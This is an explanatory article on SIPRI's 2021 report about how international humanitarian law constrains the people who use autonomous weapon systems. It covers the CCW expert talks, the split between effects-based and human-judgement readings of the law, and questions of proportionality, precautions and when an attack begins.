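# SIPRI's 2021 report on what humanitarian law requires of people who use autonomous weapons

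## The report, the UN talks it was written for, and the rules it starts from

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, by Vincent Boulanin, Laura Bruun and Netta Goussac, examines how much human judgement and control the law of armed conflict requires when a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that studies conflict and arms control, published it in June 2021. The authors find that the law already limits such weapons but gives no general answer on how much human involvement it requires, because states disagree on whether it is enough for a weapon's effects to be lawful or whether people must also make the judgements themselves.

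The report is for diplomats, policymakers and government legal advisers. The authors call it a mapping study and state that it is not legal advice. They sort the relevant law into three groups: rules on weapons and how armies use them, rules on legal reviews and advice, and rules on responsibility for violations. For each group, they ask who must do what, when and where. They take no position on whether the world needs a new treaty, and they don't set a fixed standard, such as one trained operator per weapon.

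SIPRI began the year-long project in early 2020, after several governments had called for closer work on how the law applies. The authors did desk research and, in June 2020, held a series of online discussions with experts under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. They thank 33 participants by name. Readers can check most of the report's claims about what a government thinks, because the footnotes cite public documents, but views that came up only in the discussions are not attributed to anyone by name.

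The foreign ministries of the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland funded the project, and all three governments have a stake in the debate. Goussac, a lawyer who worked for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) until 2020 and had attended the UN talks since 2017, has a smaller stake. The authors state that the views are theirs alone, and they give opposing positions enough room that the funding does not seem to have biased the report.

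### The talks in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, reported on the prospect of lethal robots, and a coalition of non-governmental organisations was pressing for a ban. The treaty's members agreed that year to hold an informal meeting of experts in 2014. Two more meetings followed, according to the *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. In December 2016 the members set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in 2017.

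Despite its name the group is open to every member of the treaty, and other states, international organisations and campaigners may attend. It works by consensus, which gives a single delegation a good deal of power. In 2019 almost every state wanted thirty days of meetings over the next two years. Russia alone held out for twenty, and the members settled on ten days in 2020 and somewhere between ten and twenty in 2021, as Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin recount in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, their SIPRI yearbook chapter on that year's talks. (As late as November 2026 the treaty's 128 members could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, as Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.)

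Before SIPRI's study, the group produced eleven guiding principles, ten in 2018 and one in 2019, and the treaty's members formally adopted them all that November. The first confirms that international humanitarian law (IHL), which restricts how parties fight armed conflicts, applies fully to autonomous weapons. The group affirmed the principles without prejudice to later discussions, so no government gave up a position by accepting them.

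Principles (b) and (c) matter most here. Under principle (b), humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and states should bear this in mind throughout a weapon's life cycle. Principle (c), which was added later, concerns "human–machine interaction", the group's term for how people direct, supervise or otherwise deal with a weapon. This interaction may take various forms and occur at various stages, but it should ensure that any use of the weapon complies with international law. When deciding its "quality and extent", states should consider a range of factors, including the operational context and what the weapon can do.

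That wording sets a goal but does not specify how much human involvement is needed, because states could agree only by leaving that open. According to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, states accepted that people could be involved at many stages but could not agree on what control each stage required. Austria, Brazil and Mexico, among others, wanted moral considerations to count alongside legal and military ones, and held that direct human agency in decisions to use force is ethically necessary. States also disagreed about terms. Most delegations spoke of "human control", but the United States preferred "human judgment", the term in its defence department's directive, and Australia proposed a "system of control" that covers everything from design and training to use. The group removed "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from its 2019 report at the United States' insistence, over objections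 from Brazil and Costa Rica. "Human–machine interaction" remained the umbrella term, and the group recorded that its "type and degree" still needed clarification.

Richard Moyes criticised principle (c) in *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019), written for Article 36, a British non-profit that campaigns for scrutiny of weapons. He granted that the principle usefully ties human involvement to legal compliance, but found it useful "only as a placeholder" for more substantial work elsewhere. One of his complaints was that the phrase "operational context" could refer to a particular operation or to something as loose as use at sea. An officer who knows only that the system will be used at sea has very little to base a legal judgement on.

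Boulanin and colleagues deliberately adopted the group's phrase as a catch-all term for control and judgement throughout a weapon's development and use. This let them avoid the dispute over terminology and focus on the law.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States have no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon system (AWS). SIPRI's report uses a working definition of an AWS as a weapon that, once someone has activated it, can find and choose its own targets and use force against them with no further human involvement. The weapon doesn't have to be intelligent, so the definition covers systems navies already use to shoot down incoming missiles faster than any sailor could react. India suggested instead that the ability to learn, or to redefine a mission independently, should be a key characteristic. Russia objected in 2019 that many existing weapons have autonomy and that this is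 not necessarily a problem. The broad definition seems better for a legal study, since weapons that choose their own targets raise the same difficulty whether they are simple or sophisticated.

That difficulty comes from two features of an AWS. First, it works from target profiles, which are sets of characteristics that its sensors can detect and that someone has chosen in advance to identify a target, such as a heat signature, a speed, a weight or a shape in a camera image. Second, the weapon's surroundings partly trigger the force. A person using a rifle or a remotely piloted drone picks a particular target at the time of the strike, whereas a person using an AWS activates it on assumptions about what it will encounter, and it strikes later, when something matches the profile.

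An AWS appeals to militaries because it can work where an enemy has cut off communications and can react at machine speed. But the people who configure and launch it will not necessarily know exactly what it will hit, or where, when or in what circumstances. Nearly every legal problem in the report arises from this uncertainty. The report defines the "user" as any person or group who plans, decides on or carries out military action with an AWS, so the user of a single weapon may be several officers at different levels of command.

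The GGE's mandate refers to *lethal* autonomous weapon systems. Boulanin and colleagues leave out "lethal", as the ICRC and some states would, because whether a weapon kills depends on how people use it, not on its design. A weapon can also do harm without killing anyone. If a system meant to destroy radar stations wrecks a civilian airport's radar by mistake, the legal question is the same as if it had shot a civilian.

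### Unlawful weapons and unlawful attacks

A weapon can be unlawful under IHL in itself or because of how it is used, and discussions of "killer robots" often confuse the two. A weapon is unlawful in itself if a specific treaty bans it, as with chemical weapons; if its nature is to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering; if it is indiscriminate by nature, because nobody can aim it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires; or if its makers intend, or should expect, it to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. The report lists fourteen existing prohibitions, from poison to nuclear weapons, none of which is directed at autonomy as such.

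All other weapons are lawful to possess but can still be used unlawfully. An AWS that recognises only warships might be a lawful weapon, but its user could still break the law by activating it in a crowded harbour. The legal argument over most autonomous weapons is therefore about their use in attacks, and it depends on three rules. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out these rules. Lawyers generally regard them as customary law too, so they bind even states that never joined the treaty.

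Distinction requires parties to a conflict to always tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Article 48 sets out the basic rule, and articles 51 and 52 apply it to people and to objects. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Objects can also change status. A school can become a military objective when an army uses it as a temporary headquarters, and it stops being one when the army moves out. The building looks the same throughout, so a weapon that identifies targets by their appearance may miss the change.

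The proportionality rule in article 51(5)(b) applies to attacks on lawful targets. It prohibits an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". A bridge on an army's supply route may be a legitimate target, but destroying it while a column of refugees is crossing, just to delay one truck, would be unlawful. The rule concerns what the attacker could expect beforehand, and the treaty doesn't specify how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify.

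Article 57 sets out the duties of precaution. In all military operations, the parties must take constant care to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and refrain from attacking if they expect the harm to be excessive. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the harm would be excessive. For example, if a commander sends a weapon against an ammunition truck and the truck then stops outside a busy clinic, the commander may have to stop the attack, even though it was lawful at launch.

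### Three kinds of control, and a missing legal basis

Some of the same people had already tried to work out what users should do in practice. In June 2020 SIPRI and the ICRC jointly published *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, by Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, including Goussac. The same three ministries funded it. The study grew out of a two-day workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, where participants worked through fictional but realistic missions on land, at sea and in the air. The organisers varied the surroundings, the target profile, the sensors, the communication links and how long the weapon could loiter, and looked at which safeguards each case needed.

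The authors sorted the safeguards into three kinds. The first is control over the weapon's parameters: the types of target it may attack, the area and time in which it may operate, the size of its effects, and fail-safe mechanisms that shut it down if it strays. The second is control over the environment, which users exercise by operating only where there are no civilians or by keeping civilians out with an exclusion zone at sea or barriers and warnings on land. The third is control through human–machine interaction, a term used more narrowly here than in the GGE. Here it mostly means that someone supervises the weapon at work and can veto a strike or switch it off.

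The three compensate for one another. If an enemy jams the radio link, the user can no longer supervise the weapon and has to rely on a narrow target profile and a good fail-safe. If missiles are coming in too fast for a person to follow, the limits on the weapon and its surroundings must be tighter. Weapons aimed at people are the hardest case, because a soldier may surrender or be wounded at any moment, which would make it unlawful to attack them. For these weapons, the authors thought closer human involvement was likely to be necessary in all circumstances, perhaps to the point where a person controls the weapon remotely and it is no longer autonomous.

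Supervision is also more expensive than it sounds. The authors cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people a robotic system needs:

*N*ₕ = *N*ᵥ + *N*ₚ + 1

Here *N*ᵥ is the number of vehicles, *N*ₚ is the number of payloads they carry, and the extra one is a safety officer. An armed vehicle with one payload would need three people. People monitor machines poorly over long periods because their attention drifts and they come to trust the system too much.

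The exercise produced no single mix of controls that suited every mission. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues did set a general standard, which requires users to be reasonably certain about the weapon's effects in its particular surroundings and to exercise judgement and intent in deciding to use force. They thought most foreseeable situations would require all three kinds of control together. Participants with quite different views of the law could accept all three as a practical minimum.

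The 2020 study acknowledged that views differ on how far existing law requires these measures, and it recommended that states clarify where the rules already impose them and where new rules are needed. The reason for a measure matters because it determines what happens when the technology improves. If a human supervisor is there only to make up for poor sensors, better sensors will eventually make the supervisor unnecessary. But if the law itself requires a person to judge, a person will still be needed however good the sensors become. The study described the available controls but did not settle how the law determines which combination to use. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac took up that question a year later.

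## Must a person make the judgement, or need only the effects be lawful?

Boulanin and colleagues found that governments and experts gave two main answers to this question, which the 2020 study had left open. On the effects-based reading, armed forces may use any combination of people and machines as long as an attack's expected and actual effects are lawful. On the human-judgement reading, the law also requires people to make the evaluations its rules call for, so an army that left those evaluations to a machine would break the law even if the machine struck only lawful targets.

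Some governments hold a middle view. They say that only humans bear the legal duties, but that humans may, and perhaps should, rely on machines when this is likely to reduce unlawful harm.

The report takes these positions from documents dated 2017 to 2021, and governments may have changed their views since. For the human-judgement reading, it cites Switzerland, which wrote in 2017 that the law was "undoubtedly conceived with States and individual humans as agents", and Venezuela, which wrote in September 2020 for the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries. For the effects-based reading, it cites papers by Israel, Russia and the United States from August and September 2020, and a January 2020 article by the defence analyst Larry Lewis. For the middle view, it cites papers by Germany (June 2020), Australia (September 2020) and the United Kingdom (November 2020),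 and principles that Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, published in April 2021.

The camps change between the question of who bears the duties and that of whether a machine may carry out the evaluations. On the second question, SIPRI's report places Australia and the United Kingdom beside Russia and the United States. Germany falls on the human-judgement side because in September 2020 it signed a joint commentary that the report cites for that position. The other signatories were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Chile, Ireland, Luxembourg, Mexico and New Zealand.

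The United States is also hard to place. In *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), it told the GGE that the rules impose duties on combatants, not machines. The middle view starts from the same premise. That premise fits poorly with the idea that a machine could hold some of the agency the law requires, which Boulanin and colleagues put at the effects-based end. The American position is effects-based mainly in its test for when a person may rely on a machine, which depends heavily on how often the machine is wrong.

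### The argument that people must judge

Boulanin and colleagues give the case for human judgement rule by rule. Put together, it runs like this:

1. The rules on attacks call for evaluations, such as whether civilian harm would be "excessive" or whether a precaution is "feasible".
2. These evaluations depend on context, and nobody can reduce them to indicators that a sensor can measure.
3. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and those are people.
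4. So people must make the evaluations, however good the machine.

Both sides accept that the rules call for evaluations, but they disagree about what it takes to make one. On the effects-based reading, a commander can evaluate in advance and build the result into the weapon, for example as a target profile or a threat level below which it must not fire. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) contains a version of this argument, that weapons that do what commanders intend can carry out the commanders' intention to obey the law. The other side replies that a commander who sets a threshold has judged a type of case, whereas the law requires a judgement about a particular attack with particular people nearby. This difference matters less when the cases vary little, as with missiles flying at a warship on the open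 sea.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: Selected issues* (October 2025), the ICRC gives the fullest recent defence of the claim that nobody can reduce the evaluations to indicators. It argues that the legal definitions of a combatant and a military objective "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula". The effects-based objection is that this describes a limit of today's engineering. People can't write down a formula for recognising surrender either, and a machine trained on examples might learn to recognise it without one.

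The ICRC also answers that users who can't understand, predict and explain what a weapon will do are firing without knowing what they will hit, and that machine learning makes this more likely. So the criteria a programmer can write down tend to be too crude, while those a machine has learned tend to be too opaque. This is a strong objection to present systems, but it doesn't show that a person must make the judgement "however good the machine", because engineers might one day build a system that is both subtle and predictable.

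The United States agrees that the duties in article 57 fall on people, but someone can bear a duty without performing every step unaided. Artillery officers already use counter-battery radar, which works out where incoming shells came from, to decide where to fire back. The phrase "those who plan or decide" also applies to only part of the article, since the clause on cancelling or suspending an attack does not specify who must act. The ICRC accepts that machines may perform technical tasks but insists that a person must determine whether the attack is lawful and whether the machine's part in it is good enough.

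The argument therefore also needs the premise that whoever bears the duty must make the evaluation personally, even if they have good reason to trust a device to make it. People who hold the middle view accept article 57 but reject this premise. The treaties neither state it nor rule it out. The GGE's principle that humans remain responsible doesn't settle it either, because, as Boulanin and colleagues point out, the principle leaves open how far people may rely on machines. They conclude that IHL gives no general answer on the type and degree of human–machine interaction, in large part because this premise is unsettled, but also because, even on a single reading of the law, the answer changes with the weapon, the target and the surroundings.

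### Distinction and the use of indicators

A target profile can miss signs that a soldier is surrendering or wounded. No gesture means surrender everywhere. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate. A soldier putting down a rifle may look much like one raising it to shoot to a sensor, and a wounded soldier may lie still, wave incoherently or crawl towards the enemy for help. The ICRC adds that sending out anti-personnel weapons that can't recognise surrender or injury, particularly in swarms, could in some circumstances violate the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors.

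Civilians lose protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and whether they are doing so can depend on their intent, which a camera might not reveal. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The thief loses protection if the theft is meant to help the enemy, but keeps it if the aim is to sell the weapons.

Additional Protocol I presumes that a person is a civilian when their status is in doubt. A weapon's confidence score measures how well an image fits a profile, and the image may fit perfectly while the person's status remains unclear. An engineer could make the weapon hold fire whenever its confidence fell below some level, but this would not cover every case of doubt about status.

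The United States, which takes the effects-based side, asks in its 2019 paper whether an operator can reasonably rely on a machine's assessment when deciding on a strike. Doing so would seem reasonable if the machine rarely mistakes civilian objects for military ones, even compared with a person, intelligence reports support the assessment, and combat leaves little time. If the machine often errs, the context contradicts its assessment and there is no hurry, the operator should look for more information first.

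Boulanin and colleagues report that some states go further and would presume anyone or anything inside a defined area of heavy fighting, sometimes called a "kill box", to be a legitimate target. The United States' *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) include a proposal that a commander can respect the principle of distinction by using an AWS in an area that is itself a military objective. Some states also accept bodily and behavioural markers, such as apparent gender, height, age and gait, as indicators that someone is a combatant. Other states and some campaign groups doubt that this is feasible or lawful. Boulanin and colleagues note that IHL doesn't expressly forbid such indicators, but they think that relying on them alone arguably falls short of what the rules require. That seems right, since a man of fighting age walking briskly through a battle zone may be a civilian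 trying to leave it.

Humanitarian law distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars, from those that become military objectives through their location, purpose or use. States and experts consulted for the report thought that AWS could probably rely more on indicators to identify the first group, and the ICRC would limit AWS to targets of that kind. The ICRC contrasts a weapon that responds to an enemy submarine's signature, and that a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger, with one that targets utility trucks the enemy has taken over, when fleeing civilians may be driving the same model.

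A related rule forbids an attacker from bombarding several separate military objectives in a town as if they were one. States have yet to work out whether this rule prohibits a user from programming an AWS to attack several targets on one mission without further authorisation.

### Proportionality before launch

Supporters of the human-judgement reading say that military advantage is not a fixed quantity, because it depends on the circumstances at the time. According to the American commentaries of 2020, a commander estimating civilian harm would consider how many civilians are likely to be in the area while the weapon is active, how well it selects targets, how many targets it may meet, how much danger each strike poses to bystanders and how well the precautions work. An analyst could put at least rough numbers on most of these. The list for military advantage includes diverting the enemy's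 attention, shaping its movements and supporting operational plans, and numbers for these would be largely invented. Even good numbers for both harm and advantage wouldn't settle whether an attack is proportionate, because the treaty sets no ratio between them.

In its 2019 paper, the United States leaves this weighing to the commander at activation, not to the weapon. One example is an active protection system, which shoots down projectiles aimed at a vehicle or base. If the system reliably fires only at incoming projectiles, and its rounds destroy themselves in flight when they miss, the commander can judge the risk to civilians to be minimal. Many on the human-judgement side also want the user to make the assessment beforehand, so the two sides are close here. The practical question is whether an assessment made before launch will still hold when the weapon strikes.

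The ICRC is stricter on proportionality. It says users must satisfy themselves that every possible strike will be proportionate, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for the whole time the weapon is active. To reduce the risk of error, the ICRC considers it essential to limit the area, duration and number of strikes, and to use autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. Under the American wording, the risk to civilians from activating the weapon is compared with the expected advantage of doing so.

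Suppose a commander expects an AWS to hit ten trucks in a day, nine on empty roads and one, nobody knows which, in a crowded market. Taken as a whole, the expected harm might not be excessive. Taken strike by strike, the commander can foresee that one attack probably will be. The American wording seems to allow the first calculation, whereas the ICRC would let a user consider strikes together only when they belong to a common effort, such as destroying the radars of a single air-defence system, and even then each strike must pass. (Part of this disagreement is about what counts as one attack.)

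### Precautions after launch

The duties to take constant care and to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack offer the best textual case for supervision. The Non-Aligned Movement and the signatories of the 2020 joint commentary inferred from them that someone must keep an autonomous weapon system under some form of direct supervision and be able to step in. The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini had already made a similar point in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), which criticised a Dutch proposal for commanders to exercise control at the planning stage. They argued that a state would then owe civilians a duty of care while its agents had no way to influence events, a serious problem for loitering weapons that search an area for long periods.

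Other governments answer that the law requires only feasible precautions, meaning those practically possible in the circumstances. They also point out that a general duty of supervision could outlaw fire-and-forget missiles, which armies have used for decades and nobody can recall after launch. And they doubt that a supervisor adds much when a weapon operates at machine speed. The ICRC (2019) itself said that a supervisor needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene and a means of doing so, but incoming missiles leave almost no time. In some conditions, these governments argue, automated air defences may take precautions better than people can.

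The objection about missiles defeats a rule that every weapon must have a supervisor, but it is much weaker against requiring one for a weapon that loiters for hours. The duty to stop an attack arises when a problem "becomes apparent". Little can become apparent in the short time a missile takes to reach a target its operator has chosen, but a great deal can during hours of loitering.

Amoroso and Tamburrini reject a single formula for human control of all weapons. They describe five levels of control, from a person who selects the target and starts the attack down to a program that does everything after activation. By default, they would have a person choose each target, but for purely defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, they would accept a person who supervises and can veto the system's choices.

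France and the United States have suggested that technical features such as self-destruct mechanisms can help to meet the duty of precaution, and the American commentaries list monitoring as one of several precautions a user might take. The ICRC replies in its 2025 paper that such features don't satisfy the duty by themselves. It adds that an attacker can't use the speed of an AWS as an excuse. If another available weapon would let a person step in and spare civilians, the attacker may have to use that weapon instead.

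The United States applies the same reasoning but concludes that using an autonomous system might be a precaution the attacker should take, if the system would pick out enemy forces more accurately than a minefield or an artillery barrage. Both conclusions can be correct, because the attacker must choose the least harmful feasible option, and that depends on what else is available.

### A machine that makes fewer mistakes

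The two readings differ most clearly over a machine that does better than people on every measurable outcome. It hits fewer civilians, spares more surrendering soldiers and destroys just as many military targets.

In *Beyond the Ban* (2022), the legal scholars Lena Trabucco and Kevin Jon Heller say they think such a machine is possible, at least for some kinds of combat. They complain that lawyers compare machines with an idealised soldier. They report that human misidentification caused nearly half of the civilian casualties in the war in Afghanistan, and that friendly fire accounted for 24 per cent of American casualties in the 1991 Gulf War. Noise, heat, fear and lack of sleep impair judgement. In one set of experiments, people who were holding a gun were more likely to see a gun in someone else's hand. Armed soldiers might make a similar mistake about the women in one of the scenarios,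 who are cutting grass with metal sickles where the enemy has attacked before. Trabucco and Heller concede that nobody has yet compared machines and soldiers systematically, so their evidence of poor human performance does not show that machines perform better.

If a machine did perform better, the effects-based reading would permit its use, and the duty to minimise civilian harm might require it. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) treats protecting civilians from unnecessary suffering as one of the main purposes of IHL. Trabucco and Heller say a ban would then mean choosing more deaths over fewer just because humans were doing the killing.

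The human-judgement reading could still allow a commander to use an autonomous weapon. For a short mission in a small area, the commander could consider the weapon's past performance and the surroundings, and determine that whatever it strikes will be a lawful target. Both readings would allow that attack. They would differ if the commander sent the weapon into a city for a week and left it to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. On the human-judgement reading, this would be unlawful from the start, even if the commander would have approved every strike.

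Both positions have difficulties. To score a machine on proportionality, someone must first decide which past strikes were excessive, so the measurement depends on the kind of human judgement the machine would replace. Those who look only at effects can partly avoid this problem, because they can prefer a machine that kills fewer civilians for the same military gain without weighing one against the other. But the proportionality rule applies to each attack, and a good average doesn't show that a particular attack was lawful. If machines would kill fewer civilians, those who require human judgement must justify the additional deaths. Much of the ICRC's legal case for banning anti-personnel AWS rests on the risk that they will strike protected people. If a machine overcame that risk, the ICRC would have to rely mainly on ethical arguments.

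Both readings still require the user to foresee whether an attack could have unlawful effects, and both would forbid an attack whose effects the user can't foresee. With present technology they will often require the same human involvement, but only the effects-based reading would allow less of it as machines improve.

### The Martens Clause

Campaigners have tried to base the need for human judgement on a more general provision, the Martens Clause, which dates from the Hague Conventions of 1899. In cases that the treaties don't cover, it leaves civilians and combatants under the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Lawyers disagree over whether the clause is customary law, an independent source of law or only moral guidance. Switzerland argued in 2017 that, at the least, a practice that runs counter to those principles isn't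 lawful just because no rule explicitly prohibits it.

Human Rights Watch, a non-governmental organisation that campaigns for a ban, developed the argument in *Heed the Call* (2018), which Boulanin and colleagues summarise. Human Rights Watch argues that treating people with humanity takes compassion and ethical judgement, which machines lack. It also argues that AWS offend the public conscience, because governments, experts and members of the public have said they are uncomfortable with machines deciding to use force against people. Supporters of this approach also argue that the clause's principles are peremptory norms, which override other rules and can't be set aside by agreement between states.

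The objections are substantial. A weapon that feels no compassion also feels no fear or hatred, and Russia argued in 2020 that such weapons reduce the mistakes that come from an operator's mental state. Opinion on the public conscience is also divided. Trabucco and Heller cite polling across 26 countries in which more than 60 per cent of people opposed AWS, but it is unclear what share, or which public, would amount to a dictate of public conscience. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that it would arguably be difficult to derive a particular type and degree of human involvement from the clause. By its wording, the clause applies to cases that treaties don't cover, yet governments on both sides agree that the rules on attacks already cover AWS. Human Rights Watch could reply that those rules don't specify who must judge, which leaves a gap for the clause to fill. Even so, the clause's standards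 are probably too vague to persuade a government that thinks only the effects need be lawful.

### The ICRC and the United States after 2021

The ICRC left the Martens Clause out of its 2025 paper and based its argument on the rules on weapons and attacks. In March 2026 it reissued the text with editorial changes and a new summary, but did not change its position. The summary states the human-judgement reading plainly: people must determine whether an attack is lawful, and these determinations "cannot be delegated to machine processes". This position allows some AWS, because people can make the determination before activation if the weapon's task is narrow enough. The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable AWS and those that target people, and restricts the rest.

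As evidence of common ground, the ICRC cites a 2022 statement by seventy states that people must exert "appropriate control, judgment and involvement". A government that holds the middle view could also sign this statement, which weakens it as evidence. The ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about what existing law requires, and gives this disagreement as a reason for new rules.

In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United States argued that IHL already provides the framework for AWS and that states should spell out how its rules apply. It pointed to draft articles that it and several other governments had proposed for this purpose. The disarmament monitor Reaching Critical Will lists articles of the same title, from Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and others, among the papers from the 2025 session. Both the ICRC and these governments want states to write down what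 the law requires of people who use AWS. The United States wants to explain duties that states already have, while the ICRC wants a treaty whose limits would bind the states that join it, whichever reading of existing law they hold.

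## Who must decide, when and where, and the three conditions for lawful use

Boulanin and colleagues call the question of whether a machine may make the evaluations the material dimension, or the "what". They also ask of each rule who must comply with it (the personal dimension), when (the temporal) and where (the geographical). They suspect that the hardest problems come from combining the four. A commander who may lawfully launch a weapon for ten minutes over open sea might break the law by launching the same weapon for a week, over a harbour, or based on an assessment that headquarters made a month ago.

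### One commander or many

Besides the officers who may count as users of an AWS, engineers have a part in the decision to use force, because their design choices help determine what the weapon will strike. According to *Factors shaping the legal implications of increasingly autonomous military systems* (2016), when engineers program a system to make decisions that the law regulates, control and responsibility pass from the traditional decision-makers to the people who develop and deploy the system.

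Governments disagree about who must make the legal assessment. Some, including Switzerland and Spain, assign it to one person, usually the commander who authorises the launch. That commander may rely on other people's work but is in the best position to judge the circumstances. Others, including Israel and Venezuela, accept that everyone in the chain of command who contributes to the targeting may share the duty. Boulanin and colleagues cite the same German paper for both positions, which suggests that the two are easier to combine than they seem.

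Critics of shared responsibility fear that it leaves nobody fully responsible. Its defenders reply that responsibility for targeting is already shared, and that this causes no problems as long as it is clear who in the chain of command decides what and when.

The reply is only partly convincing. In ordinary targeting, the last person in the chain usually has a particular target in view and can catch earlier mistakes. With an AWS, that person may have only a map and a time window. Suppose an engineer knows that a target profile also fits tractors, an intelligence officer knows that the area contains farms, and the commander knows neither. All three may have done their jobs well. Sharing the duty is safe only if someone is assigned to put such facts together before launch. The GGE's principle (d) calls for a "responsible chain of human command and control" but doesn't describe one.

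### When an attack begins and ends

Most of the rules on targeting apply to "attacks", which article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". The definition doesn't specify when an attack starts or stops. This rarely matters with a rifle, but hours may pass between the launch of an autonomous weapon and its first strike. The attack could begin when someone programs the targeting parameters, when the user activates the weapon, when it reaches the target area, or when it selects a target.

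When an attack begins matters because the duty to cancel or suspend applies to an attack. If the attack begins when the weapon is activated, the duty covers the whole search for a target. If it begins only when the weapon selects a target, users may have just a fraction of a second to cancel it, and the vaguer duty of constant care has to cover the hours before.

Boulanin and colleagues offer two ways to find the starting point. One is to ask when a person or object comes into direct danger, but this question has several possible answers. A mine might endanger people as soon as a soldier lays it, or only once somebody walks towards it. An AWS might endanger a lorry when it selects the lorry for a strike, when it identifies the lorry as a possible target, or as soon as it starts comparing everything in the area with its target profile.

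The other way is to identify the act that starts the attack. The CCW's amended protocol on mines prohibits "indiscriminate use" and defines this to include placement, so its drafters seem to have treated laying a mine much like launching an attack. The closest equivalent for an AWS is activation. The analogy is weaker if the user activates the weapon at a distant base and it starts searching only when it arrives.

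The mine analogy seems the better guide, because it ties the start of the attack to something a person does. The ICRC also holds that the attack starts at activation, and cites SIPRI's discussion of the mines protocol in support. But its main argument is that people must make the legal assessments and can make them only before activation, since the weapon acts alone afterwards. A government that holds the effects-based reading would not accept that people must make these assessments. The United States suggested in its 2019 paper that activating a weapon might not be an attack, and that a single firing might be only part of one.

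It is also unclear how many attacks one launch contains. For the ICRC, each time the weapon selects and engages a target is a separate attack, so a weapon that destroys ten radars carries out ten attacks, all of which began at the same moment. *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack*, by the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik, treats the vagueness of "attack" as a neglected cause of the wider deadlock over AWS. In an example from the Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests*, which summarises Kwik's work, the same operation counts as 13 attacks if each shot is counted separately, or 8 if each target is. Counting every shot could make AWS unusable, because the commander must do a legal analysis before each attack. Counting each activation as one attack would let a single analysis cover a lot of autonomous activity. Kwik sensibly proposes treating strikes that are close together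 in time and space as one attack, but somebody still has to decide how close they must be.

The end of an attack is a little easier to identify. Under the direct-danger test, an attack ends when the weapon shuts down or destroys itself, runs out of ammunition, or stops searching. If the user changes the target profile mid-mission, that may start a new attack, which would presumably require a new assessment. Resuming a suspended attack may not require one.

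### How long an assessment stays valid

Someone who assesses an attack in advance has to assume that the circumstances won't change before the strike. According to Boulanin and colleagues, states mostly say that no fixed limit can be set on the time between assessment and strike. The more changeable the surroundings and the more likely the presence of civilians, the shorter that time must be. Some infer from the duty of constant care that assessment must continue throughout the operation, which is also relevant to the dispute about supervision.

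The ICRC would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, partly because the legal classification of these targets is likely to remain stable between activation and strike. The proportionality assessment can still change within minutes, for example if a ferry pulls alongside a warship. The time limit on the weapon's operation should therefore depend on whichever part of the legal assessment would go out of date first.

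### How far and how wide

States have said little about how far an AWS may travel or how large an area it may search. They broadly agree that these limits depend on the terrain, the people and objects present, and what the sensors can perceive, for instance in bad weather. Distance probably matters mainly through its effects. After a three-hour flight, the information used to launch the weapon is at least three hours old, and a larger search area contains more things that could match the target profile by accident.

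In a summary of the 2020 talks, the GGE's chair proposed limits on target profiles, time-frame and scope of movement "applied in individual attacks" (quoted in Puscas, 2022, *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*). The effect of such limits again depends on how attacks are counted. If each activation is a single attack, a limit per attack might restrict very little.

Article 51(5)(a) of Additional Protocol I prohibits treating "clearly separated and distinct" military objectives in a city, town, village or similar concentration of civilians as one objective. The rule limits the area an AWS may search in such places, but it would not normally stop one from searching for and attacking several warships at sea. Within a town, it might require fresh authorisation for each target, but Boulanin and colleagues also see a looser reading that would let an AWS strike several targets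 that form part of one larger, coherent objective.

The rule refers to bombardment and addresses the danger that an attacker will shell the houses between two barracks. An AWS that strikes each barracks precisely avoids that danger, but a user creates it by declaring the whole district a target and letting the weapon fire at anything that moves there, however accurate each shot is.

### Foreseeing the effects

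Boulanin and colleagues use these rules to derive three conditions for the lawful use of an AWS. People must be able to foresee its effects, administer its operation (run it and keep it within legal limits), and trace what it did back to particular people. They say only that the conditions "arguably" follow, since no treaty lists them.

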